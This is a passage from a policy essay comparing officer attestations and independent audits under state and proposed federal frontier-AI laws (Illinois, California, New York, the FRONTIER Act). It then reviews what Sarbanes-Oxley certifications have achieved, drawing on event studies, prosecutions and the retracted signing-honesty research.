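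The auditor must also assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its duties, although the act does not require a developer to designate anyone. The phrase closely resembles the audit provision in SB 1047, which did require designation. Perhaps the Illinois drafters copied that provision without the requirement it referred to. In practice an auditor could criticise Acme's failure to put anyone in charge as a weakness in its internal controls, but could not report it as a breach.

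California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for officers and directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine also credits Illinois with going beyond California on these points. The difference between the two laws is the audit requirement.

### Who sees the audit, and who pays if it is wrong

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the agency and the Attorney General. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions. An embarrassing finding is not a trade secret, so Acme could not redact a sentence just because it said the test stopped early. But it might redact so much about the test that an outsider could not judge how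 serious the deviation was.

The Illinois act entitles state officials who ask for the report only to a version with permitted redactions, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General obtain the full text. The Illinois act requires developers to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so the Illinois Attorney General might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit. But the Attorney General would first need to suspect a violation, and the information that would raise suspicion might be in the redacted text.

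The Illinois act penalises developers that fail to get an audit, but not auditors who certify false results. Its prohibition on false statements applies only to developers. SB 1047 would have fined auditors who broke its rules intentionally or recklessly. Under the Illinois act, a dishonest lead auditor could still face penalties under other laws, lose clients and perhaps lose recognition in California, where the new criteria are due on the day the Illinois audits begin.

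A developer that lied to its auditor would face greater legal risk, because the prohibition covers any materially false statement about compliance with the framework and does not exclude private statements. Acme's published summary of the audit would also be a statement by Acme. If the auditor found three serious deviations and the summary mentioned "minor observations", the state could try to fine Acme for misleading the public.

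Illinois lets developers comply through a federal law or standard if the agency designates one. The federal incident reporting rules must be substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter, and the federal law or standard must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. Similar provisions in California and New York let federal rules replace only the state's incident reporting rules and do not mention audits.

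The three laws compare as follows. The figures are the most that the state could recover under the law itself.

| Law and document | Who makes the statement | To whom | About what | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework, model reports, risk summaries | The company; no signer | The public; risk summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services | Managing catastrophic risk and following the framework | $1 million per violation |
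| New York: framework, model reports, risk summaries | The company; no signer | The public; risk summaries go to the office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but the framework must be detailed | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| New York: disclosure statement | The company; the act names no signer | The same office | Identity, owners and contacts | $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information |
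| Illinois: framework, model reports, risk summaries | The company; no signer | The public; risk summaries go to the emergency management agency | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois: disclosure statement | The company; the act names no signer | The emergency management agency | Identity, owners and contacts | $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information |
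| Illinois: audit report | The lead auditor, who signs | The developer, which must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state | Substantial compliance with the section on frameworks | None for the auditor; for a developer with no audit, $1 million, then $3 million |

### An auditor's signature and an officer's

The auditor's main advantage is that she has much less to lose than Adler by reporting bad news. If the records show in 2028 that Acme's tenth test stopped early, the lead auditor can report a material deviation and sign without admitting anything about her own conduct. If Adler had to sign a statement that Acme complied, she would have to lie, refuse, or report a violation for which her employer could be fined. A state should therefore expect to learn more about failures from the auditor.

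The auditor still faces some pressure because Acme chooses and pays her. The act requires an audit every year, and the ban on tying payment to results does not obviously stop Acme from hiring someone more lenient next time. Very few firms may have the necessary expertise, and most of their potential clients would be the same handful of developers.

An officer can act earlier than an auditor. If she knows in March that she must vouch for a test in December, she can restart it. The auditor probably arrives when the model is already on the market, and can only record that the test was incomplete. Expecting an audit also gives a company an incentive to behave well, but that incentive is spread across the organisation, whereas a required signature gives it to one person with the authority to delay a release.

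Adler also knows things that might not be in any record. For example, she may have been in the meeting where someone decided that the tenth test was not worth finishing. The act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but Acme may require the auditor to read them on its premises without copying them or taking notes. The auditor can ask about the meeting only if something leads her to suspect that it happened.

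The two signatures also mean different things. The lead auditor certifies the results of an audit. If she worked carefully but Acme deceived her, her certification that she found substantial compliance would still accurately describe what she found, while Adler's unqualified statement that Acme complied would be false. The auditor's certification therefore has something like a built-in knowledge qualifier, along with a published description of how much she inquired. This makes it fairer to the signer but less informative about the company.

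Neither signature would establish that the model is safe. The Illinois act does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. The auditor mainly checks whether Acme did what it promised, so Acme can get a clean report by promising three easy tests and running them. Under SB 1047, the officer would also have had to vouch that the company had released no model that posed an unreasonable risk, so following an undemanding plan would not have been enough.

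Legislatures had little need to choose between an officer's signature and an auditor's. SB 1047's final text had both, and Illinois could have asked an officer to sign a short statement for the auditor to test. If a legislature could have only one, the auditor's seems the better choice, mostly because an officer's false statement is hard to discover without an audit.

An executive may still have to sign a similar statement. The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial audits, those standards require the auditor to obtain a letter in which management confirms that it has met its responsibilities and given the auditor the relevant information. Nobody has settled how financial standards apply to an audit of AI safety, so a lead auditor might not insist on such a letter. If she does, an executive at Acme will have to sign one in 2028,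 but the act does not require Acme to publish it or send it to the state.

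## Federal bills and the White House Accord of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed replacing much of this state law with federal rules. They first circulated a discussion draft, which Roll Call covered on June 4 (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill that draws on the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

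Neither text requires an officer's signature in its sections on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would still expose executives to prison for defying a government order, but not for falsely attesting to their company's compliance.

### Who signs under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the state laws do, but it defines a large frontier developer differently, as a company that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending is a "very large" developer and has extra duties.

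Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. A large developer would also have to publish and follow a framework, hire an auditor every year and file a disclosure statement. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a firm licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

| Document | Who makes it | Who signs | Penalty in the bill if it is false |
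|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | The developer | Nobody | Up to $1 million a day, if the developer knew |
| Yearly compliance audit | An outside auditor | The lead auditor | None for the auditor |
| Assessment, at least every six months | The verification organization | Its lead partner | Loss of the organization's licence |
| Response to the assessment | The developer | Nobody | Up to $1 million a day |
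| Disclosure statement | The developer | Nobody | $10,000 a day |

The bill's signature requirement for the lead auditor comes almost word for word from the Illinois act. The requirement for the verification organization's lead partner is more demanding. The partner must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the organization was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. This certification has no knowledge qualifier, but the bill prohibits only knowing misrepresentations, so an honest mistake would not breach that prohibition.

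She must also sign an opinion on whether the developer's planned fixes are adequate. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a judgement about outcomes, and it is harder than any the state laws require a signatory to make. SB 1047 would have required the chief technology officer to make a similar judgement, but the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone who runs the company to sign one.

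The developer must send the Under Secretary a report within 30 days of each assessment, summarising the findings and including the partner's opinion. A material misrepresentation or omission in this report can cost the company up to $1 million a day, even without proof that anyone knew of the error. The rule for published model reports is much weaker because it covers only statements that the developer knew were inaccurate or misleading. It also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which seems redundant because a company can hardly make a knowing misstatement in good faith.

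The Under Secretary might be able to require an officer's signature by regulation. The bill lets her set the form of the disclosure statement and require "additional information" in the developer's response to an assessment. A signed statement that the company has made the promised fixes could reasonably count as such information. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", and a developer could quote that description in court.

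### The June draft

The discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also relies on the lead partner's signature. Its verification organizations would check compliance and adequacy together for any frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act separates the two reviews and requires the adequacy review only for the very largest companies, so fewer developers would face the more demanding signature.

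The draft's transparency and verification sections, which would expire after three years, contain only civil penalties, and these fall on the developer. Individuals might face some liability under the draft's whistleblower section, which the FRONTIER Act omits. That section prohibits an "employer" from retaliating against workers who report violations, and a successful whistleblower could get twice the back pay owed. The definition of "employer" includes an officer, but it also requires that the employer pay the worker's compensation. Officers do not normally do this personally, so a court might conclude that only the company is liable.

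### Prison for defying an emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last about 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Trahan's office summarises the penalties as up to $10 million per violation per day and says wilful violations are criminal.

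The bill's text confirms both and is more specific about who could go to prison. Anyone who "willfully directs, induces, or procures" a violation faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. Executives direct other people's work, so the clause clearly applies to them.

An executive might also owe the civil penalty, but this is less certain. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert" with them. The federal court rule on injunctions uses similar wording but lists a party's officers separately. Because the bill does not list officers, an officer could argue that she was acting as part of the developer and not in concert with it.

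Suppose the Secretary orders Acme, a fictional developer, to stop using a model internally, and its chief technology officer, Ruth Adler, tells her engineers to keep it running. She has committed a crime by disobeying the order, even if she admits it to the Secretary in writing. She would also know what the law required of her, because an order must name the model, describe the restrictions and set a timeline. An officer certifying compliance with SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have had much less guidance. If the order was final, Adler probably could not argue in her defence that it was unjustified, because the bill bars courts from re-examining a final order's validity in enforcement actions.

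Now suppose that there is no order yet. An assessment finds that intruders could copy Acme's model, and Acme falsely reports that it has fixed the problem. The Secretary is reassured and issues no order, though a truthful report might have led to one. The ten-year penalty does not apply to Acme's false statement, because nobody has disobeyed an order.

The threat of prison therefore gives executives a strong reason to obey the government once it acts, but little reason to make sure the government has accurate information beforehand. The verification organization partly makes up for this. If it concludes that a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, whatever the company has reported.

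### The federal crime of false statements

Adler might still face prosecution for Acme's lie under a much older law, the general federal false-statements law (section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code), which also applies to the attestation in the foreign-investment rule. Under this law, it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The law also covers false documents and schemes to conceal material facts. The statement doesn't have to be sworn or signed, and the maximum sentence is usually five years in prison.

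Acme's report goes to a federal official who administers the bill, so the matter is within federal jurisdiction. The false claim is material if it could influence the official's decisions, and a claim to have fixed a security flaw plainly could. A prosecutor would find it harder to connect the lie to a person. Adler is guilty if she knew the passage was false and either wrote it or told an assistant to put it in, even though only Acme's name is on the report. She is not guilty under section 1001 if she honestly believed the flaw was fixed, and California's perjury law is similar in this respect.

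Section 1001 would matter most where the FRONTIER Act has no false-statement rule of its own. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, and large developers would also have to send her summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These are probably the most sensitive filings the bill requires, but its false-statement rules, unlike SB 53's, do not cover them.

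A report that Acme publishes only on its website is a less obvious case, because Acme has not sent it to the government. Prosecutors could argue that federal law required the report and that the Under Secretary relies on it. Their argument would be easier to make if Acme had redacted anything, because the bill would then require Acme to send her the unredacted version.

Because section 1001 already punishes deliberate lies, requiring an officer's signature in a federal bill would mainly ensure that a particular executive makes the statement. Federal courts treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as knowing it, so an officer who signed while refusing to look at the test records would risk prosecution. Without the requirement, an executive could leave the report to her staff and never read it, at much less legal risk because she would have made no statement herself.

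### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

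These signers were more senior than SB 1047 required, but they promised future actions and did not attest to anything their companies had already done. A chief executive who promises to hire an outside auditor and never does has broken the promise, but it was not necessarily false when he signed it. Section 1001 would be of little use against him unless prosecutors could show that he never intended to keep the promise.

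The signatures may still have some effect, because journalists, shareholders and members of Congress can ask the six executives who signed whether their companies have the controls they promised. Having no answer would be embarrassing. The accord would come closer to an attestation if the same executives stated in writing a year later that the controls were in place and that the auditor had tested them. Lying to the government in such a statement could fall under section 1001, even though the accord is voluntary.

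### What would happen to the state filings

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause would also stop states from enforcing laws already in force, and Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. If courts agreed that the clause covers these laws, the states could no longer require developers' frameworks, model reports, risk summaries or incident reports, and Illinois could no longer require its audit or the lead auditor's signature. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies of many of the federal filings and sue over violations.

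New York and Illinois might keep their disclosure statements, because a list of owners and addresses is not obviously information about catastrophic risk. Developers could argue that the clause also includes "registration" as a condition of developing a model, which is roughly what those statements are.

A state could not easily get around the clause by requiring an officer's attestation, because the part on transparency covers disclosures of how a company manages catastrophic risk. A statement to the state that the company followed its safety framework would be such a disclosure. The part on audits alone would seem to allow an attestation by the developer's own executive, since it covers only attestations by someone other than the developer.

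Individual executives could face more criminal risk under the federal bill than under the state laws it would displace, even though neither requires an executive's signature. A false risk summary sent to the Commerce Department could be a federal crime under section 1001, but one sent to a California agency ordinarily is not. Supporters of attestations might welcome this effect of moving the filings to Washington.

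The June draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. It would not displace laws about activities "upon or after" deployment. A state might therefore keep its requirement to file a report when a model is released but lose its rules on the testing that the report describes.

Neither text is close to becoming law. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that even those 11 bills had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 has to start again. In November, House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill before then, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое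 регулирование ИИ* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The provisions the article describes match the June draft.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may advance the bill without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

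The most important change for the states is "floor preemption", which Trahan announced in a summary on November 19. The federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect the public more than it does, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. Trahan had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

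A state could probably require an officer's signature under such a floor, since the requirement would add a safeguard to the federal rules. Existing state laws are harder to classify. SB 53 punishes careless misstatements that the July text of the FRONTIER Act would excuse, but its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the federal fine could reach $1 million per day. If courts compared the laws provision by provision, California might keep its false-statement prohibition but lose its penalty clause.

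## Evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley certifications

None of the state laws or federal bills that followed SB 1047 would make an AI executive vouch in writing for the company's compliance. Executives of listed companies have had to do something similar since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. With every quarterly and annual report, the chief executive and the chief financial officer each sign two certifications, one under section 302 of the act, a civil provision, and one under section 906, a criminal provision.

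After more than two decades, researchers are still unsure what these signatures achieve, mainly because nearly all listed companies had to start signing at the same time, amid several other reforms.

### The two certifications

Section 302 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, to write a rule within 30 days. Under the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), each officer certifies that she has reviewed the report and that, based on her knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, omits nothing whose absence would make it misleading, and fairly presents the company's finances.

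If officers certified only those statements, they would benefit from not knowing about problems, as they often do under knowledge qualifiers. But they also certify that they are responsible for the company's "disclosure controls and procedures", meaning its arrangements for getting information to the people who write its reports. They certify that they designed those controls to ensure that material information reaches them, that they evaluated the controls within the 90 days before filing, and that the report gives their conclusions. None of these statements has a knowledge qualifier, so an officer who had arranged not to hear bad news could hardly sign them truthfully.

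The officers must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about every significant deficiency in the company's financial controls, and about "any fraud, whether or not material" that involves management or employees with an important role in those controls. The SEC does not let companies change any wording in the certification, even where the change seems trivial.

Section 906 is much shorter. Its text in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires the officers to certify that the report "fully complies" with the securities law's reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's condition and results. The certification has no knowledge qualifier, but securities lawyers became fairly comfortable with that because the penalty applies only to someone who certifies "knowing" that the report falls short. SB 1047's perjury drafts likewise combined an unqualified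 statement with a crime that required a guilty mind.

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer vouches for | The report, the controls behind it, and disclosures to the auditors and audit committee | The report |
| Knowledge qualifier | On the accuracy of the report, but not on the controls | None in the statement |
| Who enforces it | The SEC | Federal prosecutors |
| Maximum penalty | Whatever the general securities laws allow | $1 million and 10 years in prison if the officer knew; $5 million and 20 years if she also acted wilfully |

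It is not obvious how an officer could certify a report she knows is defective without doing so willfully. In many federal crimes, "willfully" means that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, so the higher penalty is presumably for officers who also knew that certifying the report was illegal. Both maximum prison terms are much longer than the four years that California allows for perjury.

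### How companies prepare to sign

The SEC let companies design their own review but recommended that each set up a disclosure committee to decide which information is material and must go in its reports, and many did. The committee usually includes the chief accountant, the senior lawyer and the head of internal audit, and it reports to the two executives who sign the certifications.

Companies also began collecting sub-certifications, although neither section requires them. The finance manager of a subsidiary signs a form stating that the subsidiary's figures are complete and that he knows of no fraud. The head of the division signs another, relying on the managers below her, and the chief financial officer reads all the forms before signing for the company. FindLaw advised executives that a certifying officer should be able to "articulate a basis" for believing each statement in the report.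 An officer of a company with a hundred subsidiaries cannot check each statement herself, so the signed forms become a large part of her basis.

How much a finance chief learns from sub-certifications depends on what her subordinates write. If a warehouse manager discovers that the stock count is wrong and notes it on his form, she has been told in writing and will struggle to claim later that she was unaware. If he signs a clean form instead, she doesn't learn of the problem, and she can more easily deny knowing about it because she has a record showing that she asked.

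These forms improve the accounts only if managers can report bad news without damaging their careers. Section 302 gives top officers some reason to care about this, because they certify the design of the controls as well as the figures. But a finance chief could also collect the forms mainly to protect herself, and the paperwork would look the same.

### The sworn statements of August 2002

On June 27, 2002, a month before the act became law, the SEC's *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* directed the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear to the accuracy of the company's recent reports. An officer who could not do so could instead swear to the facts that would make such a statement incorrect. SB 1047 gave its signing officer no equivalent option. Both kinds of sworn statement had to disclose whether the audit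 committee had reviewed them, and the SEC published them on its website.

The commission estimated that a response would take about 25 hours, but executives had reason to take more care than this estimate suggests. The securities lawyer Boris Feldman warned them, in *CEO and CFO Certification of Securities Filings Under SEC Order 4-460*, that the order increased their personal exposure, "civil and criminal, private and governmental".

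Researchers treated the order as a natural experiment. It covered 947 companies, 688 of which had a deadline of August 14. If investors learned something from the signatures, share prices should have moved when the officers signed or when the deadline passed without a signature. Event studies test this by estimating how each share normally moves with the market, then calculating its "abnormal return", the part of a day's price change not accounted for by the market's movement.

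In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied the 688 companies and called certification a "non-event", both for those that certified and for those that missed the deadline. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, reports that they also found no significant change in trading volume or price volatility. More than 95 percent of the companies certified on time, and the rest were in bankruptcy or had well-publicised accounting problems, so investors could have guessed whether almost any given company would certify.

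"It imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit," Haslem told Yeager (2007) in *FSU researcher*, an article from his university's news service. He added that the market had already sorted the good companies from the bad. His point about the market follows from the study, but his claim about cost and benefit goes further than share prices can show. Supporters of attestation say its main benefit is that people prepare accounts more carefully. The order came too late to do that for most of the reports it covered, because companies had already filed them.

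*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) did find that investors reacted. Companies whose officers certified by the deadline had positive abnormal returns on average. Returns were higher for companies under investigation, companies that booked revenue aggressively, and clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. The paper also examined bid-ask spreads, the gaps between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that someone else knows more than they do, and the spreads suggested that this fear eased after certification.

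Hirtle looked only at banks, whose loans and trading positions are hard for outsiders to value. All 40 bank holding companies in her sample certified. She estimated a total gain of 85 to 100 basis points, or about $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion. Gains were larger for banks that were harder for outsiders to assess, such as those whose debt received different ratings from different agencies. Analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings also varied less in the following year.

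This result warrants caution. The return on the day of signing was statistically significant only for banks that certified at least five days early. Hirtle attributes this to the first few signatures settling investors' doubts about the rest. That is plausible, but 40 banks are a small sample, and bank shares tend to move together, so other news in early August 2002 could have produced much of the gain. The Federal Reserve also already reviewed these banks' figures, so investors should have learned less from a signature.

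The studies still conflict, since Chang and colleagues and Bhattacharya's team examined the same order and disagreed about the average company. Griffin and Lont's 2005 study, which Hirtle also describes, had an intermediate result, with more volatility around the signing dates but no abnormal returns. At most, the positive results support the claim that a signature reassures investors when they have a specific reason for doubt. Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock Market Reaction to CEO Certification*, proposed that how much a signature reassures investors also depends on the chief executive's own background.

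### Whether the accounts became more accurate

A price rise shows what investors believed. To find out whether the accounts improved, researchers mostly look for earnings management, which means making accounting choices that make profits look better. Managers often do this with accruals, which are revenues and costs recorded before or after the cash changes hands. If a company's accruals are much larger than those of similar companies, its managers may be inflating its profits.

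Accounts improved by this measure. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that accrual manipulation rose until 2002 and then fell significantly, while real earnings management increased. In real earnings management, a company meets its profit target by, for example, cutting research or offering customers discounts to buy early. These decisions can harm the business, but the accounts that record them are true, so an executive can honestly certify the accounts. Some of the improvement may have come from managers switching to a method that the certification does not cover.

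*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) looks instead at executives who certified before they had to. It concludes that companies with a voluntary certification were less likely to inflate their earnings, and suggests that section 302 may make other companies more credible too. The second claim doesn't follow easily from the first. Executives with clean accounts had the least to fear from signing, so honesty may have led to the signature. A signature also no longer distinguishes the honest companies once everyone has to sign.

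India offers a somewhat better comparison, because its Companies Act of 2013 made executives certify annual accounts but not quarterly results. Researchers looked for signs that managers were rounding profits up. A manager whose company earned 2.98 million rupees may be tempted to report 3.01 million, and if many managers do this, reported profits contain too many zeros and too few nines as second digits. Annual profits showed this pattern before the law but not to a significant degree afterwards, while quarterly profits did not improve. This is what one would expect if certification worked. However, the same act tightened the rules for auditors, who examine annual accounts more thoroughly than quarterly ones, so certification may not have caused the improvement.

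The American evidence has the same problem, but worse. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a new regulator for auditors and stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited. It required independent audit committees, made it a crime to destroy documents to obstruct a federal investigation, and added a securities-fraud offence with a maximum sentence of 25 years. The SEC's rule *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) both changed the certifications and required managers to report on their financial controls. Auditors of larger companies then had to give an opinion on those controls. Arthur Andersen's collapse had also frightened the other accounting firms, and investors were reading accounts with unusual suspicion.

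Any of these changes could have reduced accrual manipulation. Researchers usually separate such effects by comparing companies covered by a rule with companies exempt from it, but section 302 applied to listed companies of every size, including foreign ones. A fair guess is that certification helped somewhat, because executives vouch for the same controls that the other reforms improved. Nobody has shown how much of the improvement would remain without certification.

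### Criminal cases

Joseph Biden, then a senator, was the primary author of section 906, according to a Justice Department letter in the Congressional Record (2003). In October 2002, less than three months after the act became law, he wrote to the Attorney General and the SEC to ask about enforcement.

The first important case involved HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. In March 2003 two former executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to offences that included false certification. Smith, who was finance chief in August 2002, later testified that the new law made him balk at signing that month's report. He signed anyway, but went to the authorities the following March. This is about the clearest evidence that criminal liability for false certification can affect someone who knows the accounts are false, though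 Smith took seven months to come forward and the false report was still filed.

Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, HealthSouth's founder and former chief executive. The indictment included three counts of wilfully certifying false reports under section 906, which made him the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs testified against him. His lawyers did not deny the fraud but argued that his subordinates had hidden it from him and were now lying to get shorter sentences. On June 28, 2005, the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts.

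Scrushy's signature was never in doubt, so the certification served one of its purposes by identifying who had vouched for the accounts. But it did not establish what he knew. Prosecutors had to prove that through testimony from people who had taken part in the fraud, as they would have without the act. Sub-certifications would not have helped much, because some of the employees signing them would have been the ones inventing the figures. In 2009, an Alabama judge found Scrushy responsible in a shareholders' lawsuit, which has a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial, and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

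Convictions for false certification have been rare. In the first five years after the act, the Justice Department's corporate-fraud task force reported convicting roughly 50 chief financial officers. Only three of those convictions rested on direct violations of Sarbanes-Oxley. More than three quarters of the cases ended in plea deals. The act's new securities-fraud offence played a role in more than 50 cases, so prosecutors were using the act, but not mainly its certification section.

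One reason is that section 906 adds little to a prosecutor's case, because an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts has usually also committed securities fraud, which carries a higher maximum sentence. The certification charge tends to appear alongside larger frauds. In one later indictment, prosecutors alleged that somebody had falsified the certifications, using the name of a finance chief who had not signed them and was not acting in that job. With so few convictions, executives have seen very few of their peers go to prison over the certification itself. The threat may still have deterred some executives, since a perfect deterrent would produce no convictions.

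### Civil liability

Civil enforcement has been more useful than criminal prosecution, partly because it does not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. When the SEC adopted its certification rule in 2002, it noted that executives who signed reports were already liable for material misstatements in them, and that a false certification could lead to further commission action and, in some cases, private lawsuits.

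In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided whether an executive who files a false certification breaks the certification rule. The SEC had sued Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the former chief executive and chief financial officer of Basin Water, a California company that sold water-treatment systems, alleging that the company had reported millions of dollars in revenue it had not earned. The trial judge ruled for both men. On appeal, the defence argued that the rule only required executives to file a certification, so filing a false one did not break it. The fictional Acme could have made a similar argument under SB 1047's final text.

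The appeals court rejected the argument and sent the case back for a new trial. It held that the SEC can sue an executive for a false certification as a separate violation, and that an executive must have a sufficient basis for believing the certification before signing it. A knowledge qualifier therefore doesn't protect a signer who never checked the certification's accuracy, at least in the Ninth Circuit's reading. SB 1047 could have settled the same point with one sentence stating that a false statement of compliance violates the act.

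The court also interpreted section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley. When misconduct forces a company to correct its published accounts, this section requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to repay any bonuses and share awards they received, and any profits they made from selling the company's shares, in the year after the faulty report. The court held that they owe this money even if someone else committed the misconduct. The threat of repayment may be a better incentive to ask questions than the threat of prison, because executives can't avoid it by staying ignorant and the SEC does not have to prove what they knew.

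### Does signing make people more honest?

Apart from the penalties, signing might make people more honest by appealing to their conscience. In 2012, a famous paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, seemed to show that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom.

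In one laboratory experiment, 101 people solved puzzles for money and then reported their own scores on a form like a tax return. The paper reported that 37 percent of those who signed at the top exaggerated their scores, compared with 79 percent of those who signed at the bottom and 64 percent of those who did not sign. A field experiment used more than 13,000 forms on which customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Customers had a reason to underreport, because lower mileage meant lower premiums. Those who signed first reportedly declared about 10 percent more miles. Several government agencies moved the signature line on their forms.

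In 2020 the same researchers and two others published *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*. Five studies that tested the idea in new settings, with 4,559 participants in total, found no effect. A direct replication of the laboratory experiment also found no effect, with 1,235 participants, more than ten times the original number. The team also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers started with very different odometer readings, which random assignment should have prevented.

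The next year, the statistics blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Real mileage figures cluster around an average, with a few people driving very long distances. In this data set, every distance from zero to 50,000 miles was about equally common and nobody had driven further, a pattern that a random-number generator would produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021. In 2023, Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in the laboratory experiment's data.

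The retraction removes a popular argument for signatures, though it was never a good argument for officer attestations. The experiments compared two positions for a signature, and the paper's own table shows that people who signed at the end, as executives do, cheated more than people who signed nothing. The participants were also strangers reporting on themselves, for small sums, with little fear of being caught. Executives report on the work of thousands of people, with advice from lawyers and the possibility of prison, so the original result and the failed replications are little evidence of how they will behave. Supporters of attestation can still point to the questions executives ask before signing and the penalty for lying, but they have no good evidence that signing itself makes executives more truthful.

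### What would apply to AI developers

The drafting of section 302 carries over best to AI law, because nothing in it depends on accounting. An AI law could require a chief technology officer to certify that she had set up channels for reporting failed tests and security incidents to her, and that she had recently checked that they worked. SB 1047's requirement that the officer describe how she verified compliance was a looser version of this. Fixed wording for the certification would also work in AI law, as would the SEC's option of letting an officer who cannot certify state the reasons under oath.

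Proving that an officer knew a statement was false would be even harder in an AI case than under Sarbanes-Oxley. Both sides at Scrushy's trial accepted that the accounts were false, because accounting rules determine whether a company has earned a given sum. A prosecutor in an AI case might first have to prove that the officer's statement was untrue, which should be manageable for a process attestation but very hard for an outcome attestation. Accounting rules settle most questions before finance executives have to use their judgement, although the SEC deliberately made "fairly presents" broader than compliance with those rules. AI safety has no comparable set of rules.

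Another difference is that an outside firm audits the annual accounts before an executive certifies them. Auditors use methods refined over many decades, so an executive usually has to deceive them as well to lie successfully. No AI law requires a similar check until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and those auditors will still be developing their methods.

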